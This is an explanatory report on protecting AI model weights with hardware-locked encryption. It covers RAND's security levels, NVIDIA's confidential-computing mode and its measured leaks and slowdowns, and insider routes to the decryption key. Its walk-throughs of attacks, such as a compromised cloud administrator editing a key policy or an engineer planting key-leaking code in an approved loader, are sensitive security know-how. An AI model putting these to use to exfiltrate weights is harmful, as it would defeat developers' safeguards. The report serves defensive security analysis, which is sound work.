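# What hardware-locked encryption of AI model weights prevents, and what it does not

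## What a weight thief needs and how the encryption is meant to work

Hardware-locked encryption is a way to protect a trained AI model from theft. The developer stores the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, encrypted. A key server holds the decryption key and releases it only to an accelerator (the chip that runs the model, usually a GPU or TPU) that can prove it is genuine and runs software the developer has approved. The accelerator must still decrypt the weights to compute with them. A thief could target the chip, its software, the proof it presents or the people who look after the key, among other things.

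### Weights, and why the file is enough

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a fixed series of matrix operations, and computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The order and layout of those operations is the model's architecture. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

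On disk, the weights are an ordinary file or a series of files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND based largely on interviews with 32 security and AI experts, put some frontier models at a terabyte or more. A thief can make do with less than the full file. Models still perform decently at four bits per weight, which cuts a trillion weights to 500 gigabytes. Many models also use only some of their weights for any one token, and RAND allowed that a quarter of such a model might already carry dangerous capabilities. It advised defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

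The size of the weights still helps the defender. RAND suggested that researchers who need to run their own code on the weights do so in an environment that lets out at most a gigabyte per person per month, with a hard cap of perhaps 50 such accounts. One insider using the whole quota for theft would need more than 80 years to steal a terabyte. All 50 together would need 20 months.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weight file needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens. An engineer could memorize the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. Training costs far more. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At half a cent per thousand tokens, $78 million would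 pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. These are old numbers for old models, but nobody doubts that training still costs more than use. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, said that stealing a model instead of training one saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably a lot more when talent and infrastructure are included.

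The thief also does not need to own a data centre. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, has noted that users of models with published weights can run them on their own machines or on capacity they buy from a cloud service, which limits anyone's ability to monitor what they do. The same is true of stolen weights, because the developer's rate limits, logging and account bans work only on the developer's servers.

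### Three results for the attacker

People use "stealing a model" for three outcomes that have little in common once the theft is over.

Hardware-locked encryption is meant to prevent a thief from getting a plaintext (unencrypted) copy of the weights. A thief with such a copy can run the model on any suitable hardware for as long as it is worth running, and the owner cannot recall the copy.

Use in place means getting answers from a model that stays on its owner's machines, for instance through a stolen account or a hijacked server. An unauthorized person can do this even when the encryption works as designed. An owner who notices can cut off access, but the attacker keeps any answers already received.

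An attacker can train a substitute model to imitate another model from its answers, without access to its weights, a technique commonly called distillation. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of putting 16 million exchanges through Claude from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a single customer. The accusation does not address how closely the resulting models matched Claude. Most of RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that nobody could say with much confidence how feasible AI-specific attacks, including distillation, were.

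### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Two kinds of encryption are routine. Encryption at rest protects the file on a disk, so that someone who steals the disk or breaks into the storage account cannot read it. Encryption in transit protects the file as it moves over a network. RAND expects both even from an organisation that defends itself only against amateurs.

Encrypting weights in storage and in transit does not protect them once the model is running. The server needs the weights in readable form in its memory, and on an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read that memory. Owners of some other valuable secrets avoid this problem by keeping them offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives the examples of cryptocurrency "cold wallets" and the master keys behind website certificates, but notes that weights must be online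 for nearly all of their usefulness.

Homomorphic encryption is a method for computing directly on encrypted numbers, so that the result is correct once decrypted. A server using it would never hold readable weights, but it would have to do far more computation. Each encrypted number becomes a much larger object, each multiplication becomes a long series of operations, and a large model performs an enormous number of multiplications for every token. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that the method was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference (running a trained model to get answers) requires, and they assumed that the weights would be fully decrypted.

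The remaining way to protect weights in use is confidential computing. The weights are readable during the computation, but only inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner and operating system should be unable to read. The hardware also switches off the debugging tools an operator would normally use to look inside a running program.

### The lock in five steps

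Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design, and most proposals follow the same order.

1. The developer encrypts the file. In the common two-layer arrangement, one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the key server, encrypts the first. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The operator of the machine starts an approved program inside a trusted execution environment. The program fetches the encrypted weights, loads the model and answers requests. It holds no secrets of its own, since anyone with a copy could take it apart and find them. As it starts, the hardware computes fingerprints (hashes) of the program, of the operating system beneath it and of the start-up process.
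3. The hardware attests. It puts the fingerprints into a statement and signs it with its attestation key, a secret key that it keeps for this purpose. The statement also contains a fresh public key, whose private half exists only inside the protected environment.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program. If both are in order, it encrypts the weights' key with the fresh public key and sends it back. The host machine relays the message and cannot read it.
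5. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model. In the tightest version only the accelerator ever handles readable weights; in another, the CPU's own protected environment decrypts them first and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted channel. Only the model's answers should leave.

The scheme depends heavily on step three, in which the key server checks a signature rather than the chip itself. The server trusts that signature because of the root of trust, the first key or code in the chip, on which every later check depends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the whole scheme conditional on this root staying uncompromised and the hardware measuring the software correctly.

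Encryption also changes what a thief needs to steal. Instead of a secret file of a terabyte or more, the thief needs a key of typically 256 bits (32 bytes) and the encrypted file, which the developer may now store less securely because it is useless without the key. A limit of one gigabyte a month on outgoing data would delay the theft of unencrypted weights for decades, but it would allow about 30 million such keys through. The model's size therefore does not protect the key, and securing every decryption point (any machine, program or person that can obtain the weights or their key unencrypted) matters as much as securing the place where the file is stored.

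The encryption does not protect copies of the weights made before it is applied. Training software saves snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, and organisations make backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left both outside the scope of their design, but warned that insecure backups may defeat the confidentiality of the weights. For the training stage, they described either hardening the training servers and destroying the readable copy as soon as the encrypted one exists, or training inside a trusted execution environment so that even the developer never holds readable weights. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route that stays open however good the rest of the system is. Many ordinary research tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, also need full access to the weights.

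### RAND's attackers and security levels

Trusted execution environments existed on ordinary processors for years before anyone could buy an accelerator with one. The proposal to use them to guard frontier weights took its present shape in 2024. On 3 May of that year, OpenAI published a post that listed trusted computing for accelerators first among six measures. OpenAI described GPUs with their own cryptographic identities, and weights that only the GPUs of authorised parties could decrypt. It called the technology nascent, noted that the CPU versions had "had their share of vulnerabilities", and said success was far from given. RAND's study appeared at about the same time. Its experts disagreed about much else, but they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step, though not yet ready for production. Two years later, developers spoke about it with more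 confidence. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, announced a keynote for June 2026 with the line that confidential computing is "the control that protects the control", where the second "control" is the weights of a model that finds software flaws.

RAND's more lasting contribution is a scale that sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which of those attacks a system can likely stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and extends the scale from weights to research ideas.

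| Attack | Who, for example | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
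| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are in OC3 because they already have access, although they have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most OC5 operations. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

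The security levels are useful as a common language, but meeting one does not reliably guarantee protection, because the scale rests on expert judgement and the experts disagreed about the higher levels. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

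Hardware-locked encryption enters at SL4. RAND attached three conditions to it there:

- The trusted execution environment must withstand physical attack. RAND noted that GPU versions of the time did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside that environment and stay there.
- The environment may run only prespecified, audited and signed code, and that code may output nothing except the model's response.

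SL5 requires much more. RAND offered two alternatives for storing the weights. One is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any means. The other, which RAND expected for any model in production, is a special-purpose device similar to the hardware security modules that banks and certificate authorities use for their keys. The weights, as well as their keys, would be stored only inside that device. It could only run the model and allow limited further training, and its circuitry, rather than signed software, would enforce those limits. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. RAND also wanted the hardware lock to be one of several independent layers of defence, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail.

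In 2024 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, revises that for one case. It argues that a facility purpose-built to run finished models could reach SL5 with existing technology, including one-way data links and mathematically verified components. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. No such facility has been built yet, and the report recommends starting detailed design and prototyping.

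### Thefts on the public record

Despite this preparation, few weight thefts are known. In 2024, RAND counted one definite case, and a second arguable one, of a leading model leaking irretrievably. Judging by its references, these were Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023, and a model whose leak the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024. Confidential computing for accelerators was barely on the market at the time, so neither leak shows whether hardware-locked encryption works.

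In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies to ask, among other things, whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they also asked how many Chinese nationals have direct or indirect privileged access to "weights or weight-adjacent assets", and set a deadline of 20 May.

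Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters story, reports that Ro Khanna wrote in the autumn to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. He argued that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a click. The companies did not immediately respond. Alper noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese firms training on their models' answers, but few cases of stolen weights are known.

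A lack of public reports of weight theft should offer little comfort. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders go undetected for years. Distillation is also easier to notice than weight theft, because it requires sending requests through the developer's own service, which counts them, while someone who has copied the weights has no further reason to return.

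## Copying the file or taking over the host, with NVIDIA's confidential mode switched on

The simplest ways to steal model weights are to copy the file from storage, record it as it crosses the network, or gain administrator rights on the server and look for the weights in its memory. Hardware-locked encryption exists mainly to stop these thefts, and on the published evidence it does, as long as the CPU and the GPU work as designed. The thief in this case controls the storage, the network, the host's operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines on a shared server), but has no way into the accelerator itself.

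NVIDIA was the first to sell this protection for GPUs. It introduced the feature, called confidential computing mode, with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, people with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or building should not be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory by ordinary means. NVIDIA does not promise protection against a malicious virtual machine image, flaws in the inference software, a corrupt administrator of the key server, physical attacks, or side channels (information that leaks through timing, power use or patterns in encrypted data).

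NVIDIA publishes only outlines of how the mode works and keeps most of the software closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed the rest. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to log what passed between driver and chip, and checked the logs against NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but at the time they could assign only one GPU to each virtual machine.

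### Starting the GPU

To run in confidential mode, an H100 needs a CPU with its own trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts that machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never holds. The host then assigns the GPU to this virtual machine.

Three small processors inside the H100 do the security work, separately from the cores that do the arithmetic.

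The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. Code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the FSP's firmware, the built-in software that runs it. On some boards, a separate chip made by Microchip also checks this firmware.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver. Its firmware comes with the driver and passes through ordinary memory, where the host could alter it. The FSP therefore verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first part of the firmware before that part may run, and the first part then verifies the rest.

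NVIDIA designed the Secure Processor (SEC2) specifically for confidential mode. Gu and colleagues think SEC2 sets up the protected memory, produces the attestation report, decrypts and checks some of the incoming material, and erases memory that programs no longer need. In a talk, NVIDIA said the FSP handles the setup and attestation instead. Gu and colleagues did not determine which account is correct, since both processors are inside the protected boundary and the security is the same either way.

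As the GSP starts, it and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine use an industry protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) to agree on a shared secret. Both then derive 44 session keys from it, each for one kind of traffic. Thirty-two of the keys are for the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move large blocks of data.

In confidential mode, the GPU also blocks outside access to most of its memory, an area NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. The idea grew out of video copy protection, where a GPU has to decode a film while letting only the display read the frames. The host cannot read or write the protected region, and arithmetic cores working inside it cannot access memory outside. Copy engines move data in and out, encrypting whatever leaves.

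Finally, software in the virtual machine requests a signed attestation report. The report has room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and its signature traces back to NVIDIA through a chain of certificates. The software compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. According to NVIDIA's (2025) August release notes, the driver accepts no work until the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. Because a user can set this flag by hand, the flag alone proves little to the developer, who must rely on the key server's own check of the report.

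### How the weights reach the GPU

According to an NVIDIA post on the H100, the CPU's protection blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's memory, so the weights take an indirect route to the GPU.

1. The program in the confidential virtual machine receives the weights' key and decrypts the file into the virtual machine's own memory.
2. NVIDIA's software, still inside the virtual machine, encrypts the weights again with a session key. It puts the result in a buffer in shared memory, which the virtual machine and the GPU can both read, and so can the host. NVIDIA calls this the bounce buffer.
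3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the contents of the buffer over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-in cards.
4. The copy engine decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered it and writes it to the protected region.

Answers travel back the same way, encrypted with a different key. Gu and colleagues inferred part of the weights' route because the software that handles it is closed-source.

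The weights are thus decrypted in the virtual machine's memory as well as on the GPU. A flaw in the CPU's protection would expose them even if the GPU's protection had no flaw. The accelerator-only version of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design keeps the decrypted weights out of the virtual machine's memory.

### One thief with full control of the host

Suppose an administrator at the cloud company that rents out the server wants the weights. She has full privileges on the host and access to the storage and network.

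She first copies the file from the storage bucket, which is easy and gets her about a terabyte of ciphertext. The decryption key is on the developer's key server, and nobody can try every possible 256-bit key.

Next she taps the network and waits for the virtual machine to start. The weights cross the network in the same encrypted form she already has. The key that decrypts them also crosses, in an encrypted message, but she can't open it because the private key it requires never leaves the confidential virtual machine.

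She could instead change the software, for instance by editing the virtual machine's image to save the decrypted weights to disk. But the fingerprint would no longer match, and the key would never arrive. NVIDIA offers a developer mode for debugging, but a GPU that starts in it reports the mode and fails attestation. GPU firmware without a valid signature does not start.

An attacker who controls the host lets the approved program start, fetch its key and load the model. The server now contains readable weights, but when she copies the virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor she gets ciphertext, because the CPU encrypts everything it writes there. She also gets ciphertext if she reads the bounce buffer or records traffic on the PCIe link. If she alters a message, the GPU's check fails. It also fails if she resends an old message, because each channel advances a counter with every message.

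She then tries to read the GPU directly. Gu and colleagues simulated this attack by reading every location in the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally controls an H100, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the locations returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned error codes, and 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned values. NVIDIA has not said what all of these do, and the researchers have asked it to explain. A separate block keeps the host out of the protected region.

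Finally, she shuts down the virtual machine and assigns the GPU to one of her own, hoping to find leftover data. SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it.

The attacker ends up with an encrypted file, recordings of encrypted traffic, and a log of the traffic's timing and volume. She can still switch the server off, a risk NVIDIA accepts, but that doesn't give her the weights.

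The attacker's best remaining chance without physical tools is a flaw in the CPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications since 2022 on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX. In one of them, researchers broke into confidential virtual machines by sending them malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle something else. The manufacturers respond with firmware and microcode updates. A developer who relies on the mode therefore needs a key server that refuses keys to machines without the latest updates, though an attack using an unpublished flaw would still work.

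### What leaks between the CPU and the GPU

The administrator's attack fails only if everything that passes through the memory she controls is properly protected. Gu and colleagues identified and examined six routes between the confidential virtual machine and the H100.

| Route | What it carries | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands from the driver | Contents encrypted; headers and queue positions readable, and queue positions open to change |
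| Memory transfers through the GSP | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Contents encrypted; timing separates large blocks from small ones |
| Fault reports | Memory errors on the GPU | Contents encrypted; a counter shows when a new report arrives |
| Unified virtual memory | Page copies and address-table updates | Main channels protected; the SEC2 channel that sets them up has exposed queue entries and completion signals |
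| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed memory | Orders signed but readable; completion signals readable and open to change |
| CUDA | Weights, user data and the programs that run on the GPU | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of the leaks the researchers confirmed contains weights. They matched the traffic on the command route to 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's developer kit. An attacker cannot read or forge the commands themselves, but the exposed headers can reveal which type of command is running. By changing the queue positions, the attacker may also be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, which the researchers called a partial loss of integrity.

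The timing leak is smaller. Across 4,394 transfers, 4,096-byte blocks took noticeably longer than blocks of 256 bytes or less, so someone watching the channel can guess the size of a transfer. Gu and colleagues recommended making every transfer take the same time or adding random delay.

Gu and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover data through the scrubbing leak, though it sounds more worrying for weights because a thief would benefit if the erasing failed. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it reports finished erasures unencrypted, and the host can tamper with those reports. A false report might lead the driver to treat memory as clean too early. Even then, the memory would still be inside the protected region, and the host could not change the signed orders.

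The researchers could not check the route that matters to a weight thief. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, loads the weights, and both its runtime and its driver are closed-source. The researchers saw the CUDA driver collect two sets of session keys and inferred that it encrypts large transfers with the copy-engine keys. Some newer evidence supports this inference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, moved 8.25 gigabytes out of a Blackwell GPU, from the generation after Hopper, and counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 gigabytes. Bulk traffic is therefore encrypted, and the encryption appears to cover all bulk traffic leaving the GPU. The smaller items on this route, such as command queues and launch settings, remain unchecked.

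Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team. They mention no reply or fix. Later drivers use dedicated keys for scrubbing instead of reusing a general key as earlier ones did. One of the new keys could encrypt the erase orders but is unused so far. The researchers do not connect the change to their report.

### Models that need more than one GPU

The H100s in these tests had 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each would take at least 13 of them, so a lock that works for only one GPU at a time is not much use for the largest models.

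NVIDIA's first confidential mode for multiple GPUs was Protected PCIe, which puts eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says the attestation also covers the switches. Traffic to and from the CPU is encrypted, but NVIDIA left traffic between the GPUs, over its NVLink connections, unencrypted for speed. To exploit this, an attacker would have to intercept the links or the switches, and while the model runs the links mostly carry intermediate results, not weights. The protection is still weaker than on a single GPU, because someone who collects enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle work out parts of its weights.

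Blackwell's main addition is encryption hardware in the NVLink connections. In August 2025, NVIDIA still limited Blackwell's confidential mode to one GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed working eight-GPU B200 systems with driver version 590 in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, and NVIDIA now lists up to eight encrypted GPUs for its B200 and B300 servers. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each with about a third left for working data.

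Blackwell still uses the bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues expect a later design, called trusted I/O, to replace it by letting an attested GPU read and write the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. This would be faster, and programmers would no longer have to decide, item by item, what to encrypt before it enters shared memory. Those decisions left the headers and signals exposed. Linux added its first support for the link encryption in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

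NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, will extend confidential mode across a rack of 72 GPUs and protect the links between them. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, and Asad and Grunseid measured only the B200.

### What the mode costs in speed

An operator would probably leave confidential mode off if it halved a server's output. The measured slowdown ranges from almost nothing to about 40%, and most of the difference comes from the software.

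The GPU computes on decrypted data inside its protected region, so the arithmetic runs at full speed. The mode adds delay where data or commands cross a boundary. Asad and Grunseid compared runs with the mode on and off on one machine with eight B200s, using the same disks and models. Each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 15.7 microseconds with the mode on and 3.5 with it off. In their test program, one step of generating text involved about 181 such commands and took 2.4 times as long with the mode on. When they recorded the whole step in advance and launched it as a single command, it took only 4% longer.

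Common inference software normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while the GPU is already working on the next ones. Confidential mode also makes the GPU wait for this copy, which reduced throughput by 34 to 39% on unmodified software. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker cut the loss on a single GPU to about 1%, or 6.5% in the worst case.

| Test | GPUs | Loss with the mode on |
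|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, Llama2 7B | One H100 | 4–8% of throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, three small models taking turns | One H100 | 31–41% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | One B200 | About 1% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, a model with 229 billion weights | Eight B200s | About 3% of throughput |
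| The same model, answers of only 256 tokens | Eight B200s | 14% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s | Steps 10–13% longer, 24% in a lower-precision format |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the mode, but other results are similar. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich found a slowdown of 4 to 8% on an H100, which shrank as the work per request grew. NVIDIA claims that Blackwell runs at up to 98% of normal speed in this mode.

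Loading a model is much slower with the mode on. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second into a B200 with it on and 51.6 with it off. At those rates, filling the memory of one B200 takes about 50 seconds instead of 4. A company that loads one model and serves it for weeks will hardly notice, but one that keeps swapping models will. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) had three models take turns on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with the mode off, although the models answered equally fast in either mode once loaded.

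With several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink connections reduces their bandwidth by 10 to 18%. How much this slows users' requests depends on how often the GPUs exchange results. The effect is greatest during prompt processing, so it slows short answers more than long ones. In training, NVLink encryption accounts for all of the performance loss.

The slowdown is larger for models that span several servers, because confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card. On H100s, Chrapek and colleagues put the resulting limit at about 3 gigabytes per second between confidential machines, compared with 40 without the mode. The mode also disables the usual GPU timing and profiling tools because they could leak information, which makes software harder to tune.

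If a developer serves one large model from eight-GPU Blackwell servers and has patched its software, speed is therefore no longer a good reason to leave confidential mode off. The case for turning it on is weaker for training, where a tenth of the computing budget is a lot of money.

### Keeping the ciphertext

The administrator can keep her copy of the encrypted file at very little cost. If the key leaks in two years, she can decrypt the file then.

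A developer who notices the theft has few ways to protect the stolen copy. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key protects only copies made afterwards, because the stolen copy still opens with the old key. Replacing the accelerators, patching the firmware or dismissing the administrator does not help either. If the developer destroys every copy of the old key, the thief has to break the cipher to read the weights.

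That cipher is normally AES, which researchers have attacked in public for more than two decades without finding a practical break. The public-key step is a more likely weak point. The administrator has recorded the message that carried the weights' key, and if the virtual machine's public key uses an older scheme, based on elliptic curves or factoring, a large enough quantum computer could one day recover the weights' key from that recording. Newer public-key schemes are meant to resist this attack, so a developer who expects the weights to matter for many years should use one now.

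Recorded PCIe traffic is less useful to an attacker than a copied file, because it contains the same weights encrypted under session keys that exist only as long as the session lasts. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with superuser access could capture this ciphertext and try to break it or its key. The attacker's chances improve as one key encrypts more data, but they stay very small. The usual remedy is to change keys regularly, but in August 2025 neither Protected PCIe mode nor Blackwell supported this. Operators of H100s in Protected PCIe mode have to shut down and restart the virtual machine to get new keys. The H100 avoids using the same counter value twice under one key, which is the worst mistake with this kind of encryption. When the counter runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes.

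The stored file is the better target because the developer has to keep its key for as long as they want to run the model. If the developer guards the encrypted file loosely, thieves can copy it, and its protection then depends on the key staying secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing. It is therefore still worth limiting outgoing data and the number of people who can read the storage bucket after the weights are encrypted.

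## Insiders who control the release of the key, in Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design

If the hardware works as designed, an administrator who has copied the encrypted weights gets no closer to decrypting them by attacking the server. A colleague with rights over the key server could help her far more. The key server releases the weights' key to any request that satisfies its policy, which specifies who may ask and which program they must be running. Anyone who writes that policy, or approves or builds the program, could try to steal the weights, and an outsider who takes over one of their accounts can use that person's access.

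Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic analyzed these routes in a June 2025 paper. Pattern Labs said the paper goes beyond the brief directions on confidential computing in RAND's study, and it does on the key server.

### From knowing a key to having permission

In the two-layer arrangement, a master key in the key server encrypts ("wraps") the data key, which encrypts the weights. The wrapped data key can be stored with the encrypted weights. Each time a server starts, the approved program sends its attestation and the wrapped key to the key server. If the attestation satisfies the policy, the key server unwraps the data key and returns it encrypted with the temporary public key from the attestation.

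The master key never leaves the key server. A well-made server performs a few fixed operations with the key, such as decrypting, and has no command for exporting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count this as an advantage because a thief has to get permission to use the key and can't succeed just by learning a secret. This is a real obstacle for an outsider, but not much of one for an insider whose job is to grant permissions.

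### Where the key server sits

The most convenient place for the key server is the key service of the cloud provider that hosts the model, under the developer's account. Some of these services can already check attestations, so the developer has little to build. But the developer's cloud administrators can edit the key-release policy, and the provider has physical and network access to the service. A provider that stores the encrypted weights and runs the key service has everything it needs to read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this placement breaks the assurance that the provider cannot read them.

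The developer can instead run its own key server, on its premises or with a different cloud company. The company that hosts the model then has the encrypted file but not the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which seems too strong. An administrator can no longer make the edit through the cloud account, but the key server also has an administrator, who can change its rules or software unless something else prevents it. The developer also takes on work the cloud company would have done. It has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network, and check attestations, which is easy to get wrong.

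The key server can also run inside the trusted execution environment, next to the program that runs the model. The key is generated there and never leaves, as RAND requires at SL4 and SL5. Neither the cloud provider nor the developer's administrators can read it just by administering the machine. However, some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the key has to stay in the encrypted memory of a program that runs continuously. A power cut would destroy the key and make any weights encrypted under it unreadable. A sensible developer would therefore keep a backup of the key, but the backup procedure adds another decryption point. A new version of the program also needs the old version's key, so someone must have the authority to approve which program receives it.

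### One edited policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that runs its model on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and keeps its master key in the AWS key service. An attacker takes over the developer's AWS administrator account. She uses it to find the storage bucket that holds the encrypted weights and to identify the master key that protects them. She then edits the key's policy to give herself permission to decrypt, and decrypts the weights.

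With one account, the attacker can get a plaintext copy of the weights without touching an accelerator or forging an attestation, even though every part of the encryption works as designed. A cap on outgoing data might not help, because in the two-layer arrangement only the 32-byte data key has to leave the key service, and the attacker may have copied the encrypted file months earlier.

Permission to edit the policy is therefore as good as permission to decrypt. A developer that counts only the accounts allowed to decrypt will undercount its decryption points, because it leaves out accounts that can edit the policy or give others that right. Attackers can gain use of such an account by deceiving or recruiting its owner, infecting her workstation, or finding a leaked access token.

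A careless policy can do the same damage as a malicious edit. If one rule accepts decryption requests from outside the protected environment, whoever controls the source of those requests can decrypt the weights. Releasing the key to a program in debug mode is just as bad, because the operator can look inside the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one master key, since a thief who gains use of that key may be able to decrypt them all.

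### A leaking program with a valid approval

An engineer with no rights over the policy can attack through the program instead, because the key server checks that a machine is running the approved program but not that the program is free of malicious code. Suppose she adds code that sends the data key out with the model's answers. If her colleagues approve the change, the developer adds the new program's fingerprint to the policy, and every server that runs the program leaks the key while presenting a valid attestation.

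Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a short post that accompanied the paper, describes a small trusted loader as a defence. The loader decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator and accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's continuous integration server, which builds and tests code changes. The signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code.

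How much a malicious change could leak depends on which program it alters. The programs that the loader accepts run on the accelerator and, by Anthropic's description, would handle the weights but not the key, so a thief would have to get hundreds of gigabytes out. Anthropic is considering an extra limit on outgoing data for servers that hold readable weights, which would slow the theft. A malicious change to the loader itself could expose the key. The key is only 32 bytes, so the limit would not stop it from leaking. The loader should rarely need changing, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect one well-designed loader to serve a wide range of models. Reviewers can therefore examine each new version closely, but if they miss something, every model it loads is at risk.

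Review probably catches careless flaws better than deliberate ones. A dishonest engineer can write a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, try to hide it from the reviewers, and exploit it later. Attackers who have infected an honest engineer's workstation can also slip code into the program as she writes it.

### The build system

Reviewers read source code, but servers run the compiled program. Whoever controls the build system can add code during compilation, where no reviewer will see it. The developer then approves the altered program by putting its fingerprint in the policy.

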